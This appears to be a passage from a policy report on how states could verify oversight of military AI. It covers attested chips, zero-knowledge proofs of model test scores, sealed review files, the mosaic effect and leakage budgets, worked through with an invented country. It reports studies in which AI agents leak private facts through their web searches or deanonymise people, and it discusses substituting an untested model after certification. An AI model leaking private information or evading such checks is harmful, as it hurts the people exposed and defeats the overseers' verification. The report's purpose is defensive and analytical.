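4. The chip signs a second statement, which links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. A public log records it.

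The prototype ran on Amazon's servers and tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the cost of the shielding. A test that produced a million tokens would still cost only $58, though it would take six days on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in shielding to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

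The model had to be compressed to fit in memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test, against 58.9% for the full version. The chip can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but a ministry that tested the compressed version and deployed the full one would still have tested a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

### When one side distrusts the chip's maker

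As Song points out, this method moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. If the certifying state controls the maker, it may be able to get the signing key and sign invented results, so China would have little reason to trust a signature from an American chip in a Pentagon building. If the maker is in the receiving state, a hidden flaw might leak the certifying state's model, so the Pentagon wouldn't load a secret model onto a Chinese chip.

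The two states could run the test on chips from both countries and require the results to match, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single flawed chip can then leak the model. Suppose each chip independently has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. With two chips, the certifying state could forge matching results only if both were flawed, so the risk of forgery falls from 20% to 4%. The risk of a leak rises from 20% to 36%.

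The certifying state also holds the chips and can attack them in its own laboratories for as long as it likes. Researchers have already broken such shielding in several ways, including by manipulating a processor's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that rivals develop open chip designs together, scan finished chips to check that they match the designs, and build small computing clusters that both sides can guard. It predicts that chip-based checks will remain open to circumvention until research on such problems advances substantially.

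### Proving a score without revealing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of the distrusted chip, because the reader can check them on any computer. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be "the model with this published hash labelled 294 of these 300 images correctly". The proof works roughly like this:

1. The ministry commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and to the intermediate results of the computation.
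2. Software rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials that hold only if every step was correct.
3. A hash of everything committed so far determines random points at which to check the equations, so the ministry cannot choose easy ones.
4. The ministry shows that the equations hold at those points, after adding random numbers that mask the weights.

Checking an equation at a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws many of these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. If the degree is a million, a false equation has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of passing a check at one such point.

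The ministry should publish the model's hash before it sees the images, because otherwise it could train the model on them. The images don't need to stay secret once the hash is published.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated such proofs of test scores on small models. An image network with about 20,000 parameters needed 3 seconds per answer. A language model with 250,000 parameters needed 46 minutes per token and a 219-gigabyte file to generate the proof. Other systems have since made proofs practical for far larger models:

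| System | Language model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per passage of 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Its paper *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one that follows the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the speed in the table, proving 300 such answers would take about 46 minutes. South and colleagues needed that long to prove a single token from a model more than a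 million times smaller.

Proving an answer with FlashProve costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A company would pay this for every reply it wanted to prove, but a ministry would pay it only once for each test of a new version.

Sable proves every token of a reply, but Solberg warns that its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. Sable therefore suits open models, including a neutral model used in a joint test, although the other side could rerun that test itself.

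The model in a drone is usually much smaller than these. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system, zkPyTorch, took 2.2 seconds per image to prove the output of VGG-16, an older image-recognition network. At that speed, 300 images would take 11 minutes.

### Integer copies and spot checks

A less obvious weakness of these proofs is that they give only indirect evidence about the original model. Most AI models run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, but FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a copy that uses only whole numbers. According to Solberg, Sable's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model chose a different next token from the original at about 14% of positions, and FlashProve's copy of its model did so at 7% to 9%.

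A ministry could solve this by deploying the whole-number copy instead of the original. Solberg built a server that runs such a copy, and it produced text about as fast as a conventional 8-bit version when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the conventional version's speed. The ministry would then have to repeat its other tests on the copy, because the results for the original would no longer apply.

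Spot checks are another option. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) seals a record of the whole computation in a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opens only a few paths through it. Each opened path reveals some of the model's weights, so a ministry would hesitate to use the method on a weapon. Song's design hides the weights and leaves the working model unchanged, but at its default settings it could accept a run in which almost half of the computation was wrong. Stricter settings are possible but add overhead. The largest model in the design's main tests had only 4 billion parameters.

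### Forged files, missing files and the fielded model

None of these techniques can show that a sealed file was written honestly. A reviewer who never examined the weapon can write a false report in February, and it will still match the March root. Sealing does mean that a ministry must forge any false reviews before it knows which weapons will cause trouble, but someone still has to question the people who signed the reviews.

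The receiving state also can't use a hash tree to find a file that nobody put into it, just as an attestor who samples the ministry's list can't find an unlisted system. But when the wreckage of an unfamiliar drone turns up, the receiving state can ask the ministry to open an entry for the drone that it sealed before the drone entered service.

The third gap is between the tested model and the fielded one. In Schnabl and colleagues' solution for software that runs in a data centre, the shielded computer loads a model only if its hash matches the tested model's, and the chip signs each answer. South and colleagues would let users challenge the owner to prove that the committed model produced a particular answer. Random challenges would make regularly substituting another model risky, but each challenge covers only one answer. A cleared attestor could make such challenges for targeting software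 without showing the answers to a foreign government.

A drone is harder to check because it may have no shielded chip, and foreign governments never see its output. An attestor could pick drones at random, copy the model from each one's memory and compare the model's hash with the sealed hash. The attestor should use a separate computer for this, since rigged software on the drone could display the right hash while running another model. The ministry could still load a different model after the check.

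The drone could also record the hash of its model and the images it received during each attack. If the ministry sealed these logs daily, investigators could later check which version had flown and whether anyone had altered the record. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that operators of self-driving cars could similarly show, after an accident, that the car was running the model that had passed an audit. Retraining changes the hash, so the ministry would have to seal a new one for every update.

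### What a ministry could use now

Any defence ministry could start sealing its review files next month, since the software is free and a salted root reveals nothing about a weapon. Ministries have good reason to start early, because a root published in 2027 cannot prove that a file existed in 2026.

Two parties can use shielded hardware now if both trust its maker, for example a ministry and its national auditor, or allies that buy the same processors. For rivals, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most technical verification methods need years of research before they can be used. In the meantime, rivals could practise verification on a neutral model.

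Zero-knowledge proofs are less mature as software but may become useful between rivals sooner, since they don't require a trusted chip. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated them as still needing research and development, mainly because proofs for the largest models take so much computation. FlashProve appeared two months later and has weakened that objection, which never applied as strongly to a drone's image network. A bigger worry is errors in the proving software. Computers have checked the mathematical proofs behind FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out. A ministry could begin with the image model from a retired drone and invite foreign experts to try to forge a proof.

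## Checking what the disclosures reveal together

Before sending its directive, counts of review decisions, test summaries and attestations, a ministry may have checked each of them for secrets. But a rival will read them side by side, along with budgets, press releases and satellite images. Combining disclosures that are harmless individually can reveal a secret, which is known as the mosaic effect. The ministry therefore has to check the package as a whole, though it could use the same reasoning as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

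### The mosaic effect in American law

American courts have argued for decades about what disclosures reveal together, because the Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Intelligence Agency et al. v. Sims et al* (1985). It concerned MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme that researched how to control human behaviour and involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. A lawyer and a doctor asked for their names. The CIA named the 59 institutions that consented to disclosure, but withheld the names of the other 21 and all the individuals.

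The Court allowed this. It reasoned that someone familiar with the research could often work out who had done it from the name of the university. It added that even explaining why a fact must stay secret can help a foreign intelligence service. The Court also said that judges should defer heavily to the CIA's director because they do not see "the whole picture". Justice Marshall agreed with the result but objected that the Court had adopted the CIA's own sweeping definition of an intelligence source.

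Officials can also classify a collection of facts that are unclassified individually. *Compilation* (2013), a NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows this if the collection reveals a relationship that qualifies as secret and that no single item reveals. A handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the example of project titles, which may each be harmless but can show where secret weapons research is heading when listed in full. The chapter also gives the main objection, which is that a rival who can get every item can compile the list without help. Classifying a compilation is therefore of little use once all the items are public, so a ministry has to look for dangerous combinations before it publishes the last one.

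### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic argument. He told WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that it could be extended to "pretty much anything", because any fact might become dangerous when combined with another. The worst example he gave was a case in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the attacks of September 2001, without considering what each hearing might reveal. In his abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also accepts it as a fact about the world and notes that governments usually offer it as an argument.

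The government can reasonably reply, as the Department of Justice does in its guide to the Act, that courts accept some speculation in any prediction of harm. The guide also cites an appeals court's view that the public is better off if an agency can reveal some things without having to reveal everything. An agency that had to open all its files after one disclosure would probably disclose nothing, and the same is true of a ministry deciding whether to certify its oversight.

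But courts have asked the government for very little proof. An older edition of the guide, the Department of Justice's *Exemption 1*, quotes a standard under which "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion". In 2005 Pozen knew of only one case under the Act that the government had lost after making the mosaic argument. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could use without immediately telling the target. The government said adversaries would adapt to the pattern, but the court ordered it to release the figures. Yearly counts of weapons reviews are similar, and the mosaic argument against them seems just as weak when the totals are large.

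A ministry can answer Pozen by making its claims testable. If officials want to withhold a figure because of the mosaic effect, they can show a cleared auditor which other facts, combined with that figure, would reveal the secret, and how.

### A waiver notice, a budget line and a closed bay

Under American law, the notice informing Congress of a waiver must describe the weapon. Suppose another state publishes such notices, and a rival knows that this state has 40 autonomous weapons in development.

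| What the rival reads | What it adds | Programmes that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver notice, March | An uncrewed boat may skip review for six months because of urgent need | 8 |
| Budget line, April | Extra money to buy armed boats early | 3 |
| Warning to sailors, May | A bay is closed for five nights of live firing, and only one of the three builders tests there | 1 |

The rival now knows which boat will enter service without the usual review and roughly when. It also knows that the boat's live firing lasted five nights. Officials in different offices wrote the three documents, and none of them disclosed a secret.

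The ministry can't hide the closure, because ships need the warning, and the legislature may insist on publishing the budget. But the ministry can change the waiver notice to report only at the end of the year that one waiver was in force, and leave the description to a classified annex. The rival will still see that someone is in a hurry to buy boats, but it can only guess that a boat was the weapon that skipped review. The drawback is that the receiving state can't tell whether the waiver covered a missile boat or a harmless decoy.

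### Six yes or no answers

Repeated disclosures can also leak a single fact. Suppose a ministry tests an air-defence system every year and announces only whether the system detected a small aircraft at the required distance. A rival initially knows that the detection range is between 0 and 64 km, and the true figure is 37.4 km.

| Year | Required distance | Result | What the rival knows |
|---|---|---|---|
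| 2027 | 32 km | Pass | 32–64 km |
| 2028 | 48 km | Fail | 32–48 km |
| 2029 | 40 km | Fail | 32–40 km |
| 2030 | 36 km | Pass | 36–40 km |
| 2031 | 38 km | Fail | 36–38 km |
| 2032 | 37 km | Pass | 37–38 km |

Each answer halves the interval, so after n answers its width is

64 / 2ⁿ km

Six answers narrow the detection range to a 1 km interval, and ten would narrow it to about 60 metres. Real detection ranges vary with the weather and the target, so nobody would learn the figure this precisely.

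A receiving state that negotiates the standard each year could propose these distances, though a ministry would not choose them itself. A ministry can also reveal the range by trying to improve its standard each year. If it starts at 20 km and raises the requirement by 5 km a year, the system passes four times and then fails at 40 km, so the rival learns that the range is between 35 and 40 km. The simplest protection is to keep the same requirement until the system changes, because repeating an answer reveals nothing new. After some years, though, passing an old standard may no longer mean much.

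### What people and AI models have pieced together

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' runs and bicycle rides. The map contained no names, which protected individual runners, but in January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, including routes that soldiers jogged. In a city, thousands of tracks blur together, but in a desert the few people with fitness trackers were often foreign troops, so their tracks stood out.

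For *Information Environment* (2025), investigators at GAO, the US audit office, looked for similar problems by searching for public information about the armed forces. They used what they found to build four hypothetical attacks. In one, an enemy predicts an aircraft carrier's route by combining Navy press releases about port visits with ship-tracking websites and posts by sailors' families. In another, the investigators started from a press release about a service member who had finished sniper training, and found a date of birth and photos of the person's family.

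Pentagon security officials called the scenarios realistic, but the scenarios are mainly evidence that the pieces of information are available. GAO also mentions a real case from 2011, when a military enthusiast's social media posts revealed details of American air operations in Libya. Of the ten military organisations the auditors examined, nine had gaps in their training on these risks, and eight had not assessed the threat in all the required areas.

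AI models make this work easier. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), Patil and colleagues gave several AI agents harmless pieces of a private fact and had another agent question them. Agents that only reasoned step by step blocked about 39% of the dangerous questions. Agents that also considered what the questioner might be trying to work out blocked up to 97%, but they could be less helpful with harmless requests.

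In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required searching both invented company files and public web pages. A second model saw only the web searches and tried to infer what was in the files. In one example, two searches about a shop's online growth in 2020 and a third containing the figure 15% together revealed that its traffic had grown by 15%. When one small model did the research, the second model learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the small model to protect privacy reduced this to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training it only to do the tasks well made it leak more.

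Models can also identify people. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an agent could combine a researcher's post about a first conference paper, another post that shows a city, and the conference's public list of papers. The list names the researcher as an author, but no single source links that name to the posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested AI agents on real online profiles without names, links or account handles, but with details such as institutions and interests. It found that the agents could identify the owners of such profiles by searching the web.

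None of these experiments involved military secrets, which governments guard more carefully than people guard details about their hobbies. But a ministry should assume that a rival can now compare any new disclosure with everything the ministry has ever published.

### Release controls and what they cost

| Control | How it helps | What it costs in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form and timetable | Neither the date nor the choice of facts gives anything away | The ministry can't quickly answer doubts after an accident |
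| Bands in place of exact figures | Small changes stay hidden | Readers can't see small declines or check totals |
| Delay | Plans and trials are over before a rival reads about them | The evidence may describe an old version or a former review board |
| Minimum counts, such as "fewer than five" | A figure can't point to one weapon | Nobody can tell one refusal from four |

A fixed form should also cover refusals to answer. If officials say "no" whenever the answer is no and "no comment" whenever it is yes, "no comment" reveals a yes. So they have to refuse the same questions every year, even when the true answer is harmless.

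Readers can defeat several of these controls with simple arithmetic. Suppose a ministry reports 36 cases, with 27 approved, 6 sent back and "fewer than five" refused. A reader can subtract to find that it refused three, so the ministry also has to hide the total or one of the other figures. Three-year totals have a similar weakness if they overlap. If the total was 36 for 2026–2028 and 48 for 2027–2029, there were 12 more cases in 2029 than in 2026. If an official has mentioned that there were 10 cases in 2026, readers can work out that there were 22 in 2029. The ministry should therefore use three-year periods that don't overlap and publish each total only once, after the period has ended. Delaying publication gives little protection, however, when the disclosure reveals a weakness that will last as long as the weapon.

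Someone also has to read all the disclosures together. The Department of Justice describes a case in which the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the director of the CIA each spoke publicly about drone strikes. None of them said outright that the CIA had an interest in the strikes, but a court ruled that after their statements the agency could no longer plausibly deny having one. According to GAO, public affairs staff are often the first people in the Pentagon who could notice such combinations, but their social media policy does not mention the office in charge of operational security.

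A state could have one office clear every disclosure about military AI, checking each against a record of what the ministry, its contractors and its auditors have already published. The office might also remove embarrassing facts, and auditors would lose some of their independence if it could edit their reports. Each time it objects, it should therefore have to name the facts that together would reveal the secret, and an auditor with security clearance should be able to overrule it. The state could publish the number of objections each year.

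The best check is to have a team try to reconstruct the secrets before release. According to Williams, an appeals court judge, the FBI's director described a test called "Operation Mosaic" in 1982, in an article on how innocuous releases under the Freedom of Information Act could be combined. A ministry could run its own test like this:

1. Officials write 20 questions about facts that must stay secret, such as which boat skipped review.
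2. The team has no access to secret files. It answers the questions from public material, and says how confident it is.
3. The team reads the draft package and answers again.
4. Officials compare both sets of answers with the truth.

If the team gets 4 answers right before reading the package and 5 afterwards, the package has probably revealed little. If it gets 9 right afterwards, officials should remove or blur items until the score falls. The team should use AI models, as a rival would, but run them on its own computers with a stored copy of the public material, because web searches could reveal what it was looking for, as happened in *MosaicLeaks*.

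This check barely reduces assurance, because it removes only items shown to help a rival. But a failed reconstruction doesn't prove the package is safe, since a rival has more time and may have spies.

### Why leakage adds up

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a precise way to add up what a series of releases reveals. It was designed for statistics about people. Before publishing a figure, the publisher adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were different. In symbols, a method M has this property at level ε if

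P(M(D) = x) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = x)

for every possible result x and every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one record. For a weapons review office, the record might be whether it refused a particular drone.

Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio, like the one a receiving state uses to judge oversight. Here it limits what a rival can learn, since one release can multiply the rival's odds about the drone by at most e^ε. If the noise in each release is independent, the limits multiply, so the values of ε add:

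e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + …)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the rival starts out 50% confident that the office refused the drone. One release can raise this to at most 52%, ten to 73%, and thirty to 95%. Each release is almost harmless, but a ministry that approved them one at a time could eventually reveal the secret.

Adding noise works well for a census but badly for a review office. At ε = 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so a true count of 36 cases could easily appear as 25 or 50. Readers could no longer check one year's figures against the next, and a government that invented its figures could blame any discrepancy on the noise.

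### Keeping a limit on total leakage

A ministry can track how much its answers reveal in total without adding noise to them. The natural unit for exact answers is the bit, which is the most that one yes or no answer can reveal on average. A score reported in one of four bands can reveal at most two bits on average. Adding up the bits from several answers gives an upper limit on what they reveal together on average, whatever else the rival knows.

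In the air-defence example, the ministry might decide that a rival must never be able to narrow its estimate of the detection range to an interval less than 16 km wide. Narrowing the interval from 64 km to 16 km takes two halvings, so the limit is two bits. The ministry could use them for two pass-or-fail statements, or for one score reported in four equal bands. It would then publish nothing more about the range, though it could still disclose how many trials it had run and who had checked them.

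The average can mislead, because a surprising answer reveals more than one bit. If the required distance were 60 km, a pass would leave an interval of only 4 km. The clearing office should therefore work out how wide an interval each possible result would leave before the test. It should also commit to publishing the result either way, since a rival would take silence as a sign of failure.

After an upgrade, the ministry can relax the limit, but it should still count what it disclosed about the old system. If the old system could detect an aircraft at 32 km, the new one probably can too. The ministry should also keep some of the limit in reserve. If it uses both bits on routine announcements, it will have nothing left to disclose when an accident makes other governments doubt its tests.

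The record of what has leaked would be useful to a spy, so it has to stay secret. That raises Pozen's problem again, because a ministry could claim to have reached its limit whenever a disclosure would be embarrassing. A cleared auditor could read the record, repeat the calculations and report whether the limit had been reached, without revealing the limit or the range.

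## Assembling a package: a worked example

A ministry that limits how much it reveals in total still has to choose which facts to reveal. Consider an invented country, Halvia, which has 40 covered systems and wants to reassure both an ally and a suspicious rival. (All figures for Halvia are invented.)

In the past three years, Halvia's review office examined 34 of the 40 systems. It approved 27 at the first attempt, sent 5 back for changes and refused 2. Officials exempted 5 of the other 6 systems, and the minister waived review of the last one. A rival could use such small numbers to identify particular weapons, so Halvia combines them in its public totals, reporting 7 systems as "sent back or refused" and 6 as "exempted or waived".

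### Versions for the public, the ally and the rival

| Item | Public | Ally | Rival | Claim it mainly supports | Likelihood ratio | Secrecy cost (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Full text | Full text and secret annex | Full text, with written confirmation that it is in force | Rules exist | 1.2 | 0 |
| Statutory report | Three-year totals | Yearly totals, and the names of systems its troops may work beside | Three-year totals, and the date parliament received the report | A named body reviews every covered system | 1.5 | 4 |
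| Critical watchdog report | Redacted text | Redacted text, and findings on shared systems | Redacted text, and a list of corrections | Systems were tested to the standard | 6 | 3 |
| Joint demonstration | Short joint statement | Results and logs | Results and logs | Systems were tested to the standard | 1.3 | 4 |
| Cleared attestation | Date of the visit | Full letter | Full letter | The body applies the rules and can refuse | 5 | 0 |

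The last two columns describe the rival's version. Although the watchdog report is more embarrassing than the totals, it scores lower for lost secrecy, because Halvia can fix a gap in its testing but can't take back a number the rival has seen. The attestation scores 0 only if the attestors keep what they read secret. They are a lawyer and an engineer from a neutral country, and the rival picked them from a list.

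The ally is mainly concerned about what will operate near its people. In June 2026 Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory, and how regularly. Halvia could offer its ally such briefings without including them in the package for its rival.

States already tailor reports to their readers. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty report every year on their arms imports and exports, and can restrict a report to the treaty's secretariat and the other parties. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026) shows that 30% of the reports for 2025 were not public, up from 8% for 2015. Parties also file an initial report on how they carry out the treaty. In May 2016, 2 of 47 initial reports were private, compared with 23 of 93 in August 2025 (Stimson Center 2025).

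Halvia should assume that the ally's version will leak one day, so while that version can contain more than the rival's, it must not contradict it. "Five exempted and one waived" is consistent because it adds up to the six that the rival was told about.

### Combining the evidence

If the five items are independent, the rival can multiply their ratios:

1.2 × 1.5 × 6 × 1.3 × 5 ≈ 70

A rival that started 50% confident that Halvia's oversight was real would become about 99% confident, and one that started at 20% would reach 95%.

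Making the pieces of evidence independent is the difficult part. Suppose the watchdog read 19 of the 40 files and the attestors read the other 21, so that outsiders have seen every file. If the attestors had instead reread the watchdog's 19, their letter would show that the watchdog had described those files correctly, but the ministry could have fooled both by rewriting the files beforehand. The letter's likelihood ratio might then be 1.5 rather than 5, and the product of all the ratios about 21. The rival that started at 50% would reach about 95%, and the one that started at 20% only 84%.

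*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) repeats Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one, but not as good as two newspapers with their own reporters. The attestors who reread the watchdog's files are like the second newspaper using the wire report. Safety engineers sometimes use a stricter rule, such as the method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which adds up independent evidence but averages dependent evidence.

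Governments have made this mistake, with serious consequences. Between January 2000 and September 2001, an American military intelligence agency circulated "almost 100 reports" from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. He had invented his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN that Iraq had biological weapons. Two official inquiries found that this claim rested mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

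*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Twenty reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.9 independent ones, while five with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 3.6. Halvia would therefore do better to send five documents from separate offices than twenty from the same one.

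The rival's initial confidence in Halvia's oversight matters about as much as overlap between the sources of evidence. Halvia would need seven more independent documents, each as good as its directive, to make up for the attestors rereading the watchdog's files, and eight to make up for a rival that starts at 20% confidence instead of 50%.

Even 99% is somewhat too high, because the statutory report, the audit and the attestation all rely on the ministry's list of 40 systems. If the list is incomplete, all three are misleading in the same way.

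The figure also concerns whether oversight is real or a sham, not whether all five claims hold. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in each claim to get the confidence that all of them hold. If the rival is 95% sure of four claims but only 70% sure that Halvia's forces follow the rules when using the AI, its confidence in all five is 57%. Raising the 70% to 80% would bring the total to 65%, whereas raising one of the others to 99% would bring it to only 59%. No item in Halvia's package is mainly about how its forces use the AI, so its next disclosure should probably be the findings of an accident investigation.

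### Removing one item at a time

The table shows how confident a rival would be without each item if it started at 20%. If Halvia drops the watchdog report, the attestation no longer overlaps with any other item, so its ratio returns to 5.

| Item removed | Confidence if the attestors read new files | Confidence if they reread the watchdog's files | Secrecy cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 84% | – |
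| Directive | 94% | 81% | 0 |
| Statutory report | 92% | 78% | 4 |
| Watchdog report | 75% | 75% | 3 |
| Joint demonstration | 93% | 80% | 4 |
| Attestation | 78% | 78% | 0 |

The attestation gives the most assurance relative to what it reveals, provided the attestors read new files and don't leak. The watchdog report gives slightly more assurance but reveals a moderate amount. Dropping both the statutory report and the joint demonstration would still leave the rival's confidence at 90%. The joint demonstration is the better one to cut. Halvia should probably keep the statutory report, because the rival needs its totals to notice later if refusals stop or systems disappear.

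The table understates the directive's value because it assumes that the rival never expected one. If the rival did expect a directive, its absence would have a ratio of 0.25, as in the earlier example, and the rival would reach only 79% even if Halvia sent everything else. Leaving out an expected directive would therefore lose Halvia 16 percentage points, compared with the one-point gain from sending it shown in the table.

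### Order of release and renewal

Before the first release, Halvia numbers its 40 systems, seals their files and has a team try to reconstruct secrets from the whole package. It then signs the certification and announces a timetable, so it can't quietly cancel the attestation if the visit goes badly.

| Date | Release | Renewal | Confidence of a rival that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Directive | Confirmed every January, and within 30 days of any change | 23% |
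| March 2027 | Statutory report | To parliament every March; new public totals in March 2030 | 31% |
| June 2027 | Watchdog report | Follow-up audit in June 2029 | 73% |
| October 2027 | Joint demonstration | October 2029, or when another unit takes over testing | 78% |
| June 2028 | Attestation | June 2030, or when the review office gets a new head | 95% |

The order matters because the watchdog has to finish before the attestors arrive, or they couldn't avoid its files. It also lets Halvia see how the rival treats the earlier items before granting the riskiest access. The order doesn't affect the final figure, since the ratios multiply to the same product.

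Waiting until 2028 for the attestation means one of the two strongest items is renewed every June. But the watchdog report will be a year old by then, so the 95% is slightly too high.

The Arms Trade Treaty also sets a fixed date. Its yearly reports are due on 31 May and may leave out national security information, according to the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025).

### What the receiving state should watch for

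After the first release, the rival should look for signs that Halvia's oversight is weakening, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Halvia misses a date | Too few people to write and clear the report | When did parliament receive its version? |
| The office refuses nothing for years | Developers drop weak proposals early | How many projects did developers change or withdraw after advice? |
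| The office loses staff | It has stopped duplicated work | How many systems does each reviewer handle, and who decided which ones to drop? |
| Systems get new names and leave the list | Engineers merged, rebuilt or retired them | What was each system's old number, and what does it do now? |
| More of the report moves into the annex | The armed forces have more secret systems | Which headings moved, and did a cleared auditor agree? |

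Missed dates are weak evidence on their own. According to Nijs, no more than half of Arms Trade Treaty reports arrived on time for any year since 2015. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) attributes many reporting problems to a lack of resources and capacity. That is a weaker excuse for a country that can field 40 military AI systems than for a small state with two officials in its export office. If parliament received its version on time, the delay probably arose in preparing the foreign version.

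Halvia's public totals combine refusals with systems sent back, so the rival can't tell from them whether refusals have stopped. The attestors could solve this by stating whether the office had refused at least one system, without giving the number.

When staff numbers fall, the rival should also ask about rank. The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office removed deputy directors who ranked roughly with two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A junior official may find it much harder to tell a general that a weapon has failed. GAO found that the cuts had also streamlined some processes, which supports an innocent explanation. The Office of Senator Warren usefully asked whether the armed services or defence companies had helped choose the programmes that the test office stopped overseeing.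 If Halvia's weapon developers helped choose which systems left the list, the innocent explanation would be much less convincing.

A ministry can take a system off the list without renaming it by widening an exemption. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 edition of the American directive exempted some networked defensive weapons even when their human supervisor is somewhere else. A ministry can also keep calling a weapon experimental after soldiers have started using it. Some relabelling is honest confusion, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Just Security notes. Permanent numbers make it easier to find out what happened to a system, since Halvia would have to account for number 17 whatever it is now called.

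The rival can compare the answer with its own intelligence. If Halvia says it retired number 17 but a satellite photographs it on a runway, the rival has evidence that the answer was false. The International Atomic Energy Agency has similarly benefited from satellite images and documents supplied by its members, for example over Iran's undeclared enrichment, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

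An annex can take up a larger share of the report even if the ministry withholds no new kinds of information. Suppose the public part is always 4 pages long and the annex has one page per system. If the number of systems rises from 20 to 40, the annex's share rises from 83% to 91%. The rival should therefore compare the headings from year to year instead of counting pages.

Warning signs can also depend on one another. At the Pentagon's test office, one order cut the staff and probably helped shorten the oversight list. Suppose all five signs appear in Halvia, and each is twice as likely under sham oversight as under real oversight. If a rival was 95% confident that the oversight was real and treated the signs as independent, its confidence would fall to about 37%. But if one budget cut caused all five, they are little more evidence than a single sign, and its confidence should fall only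 to about 90%.
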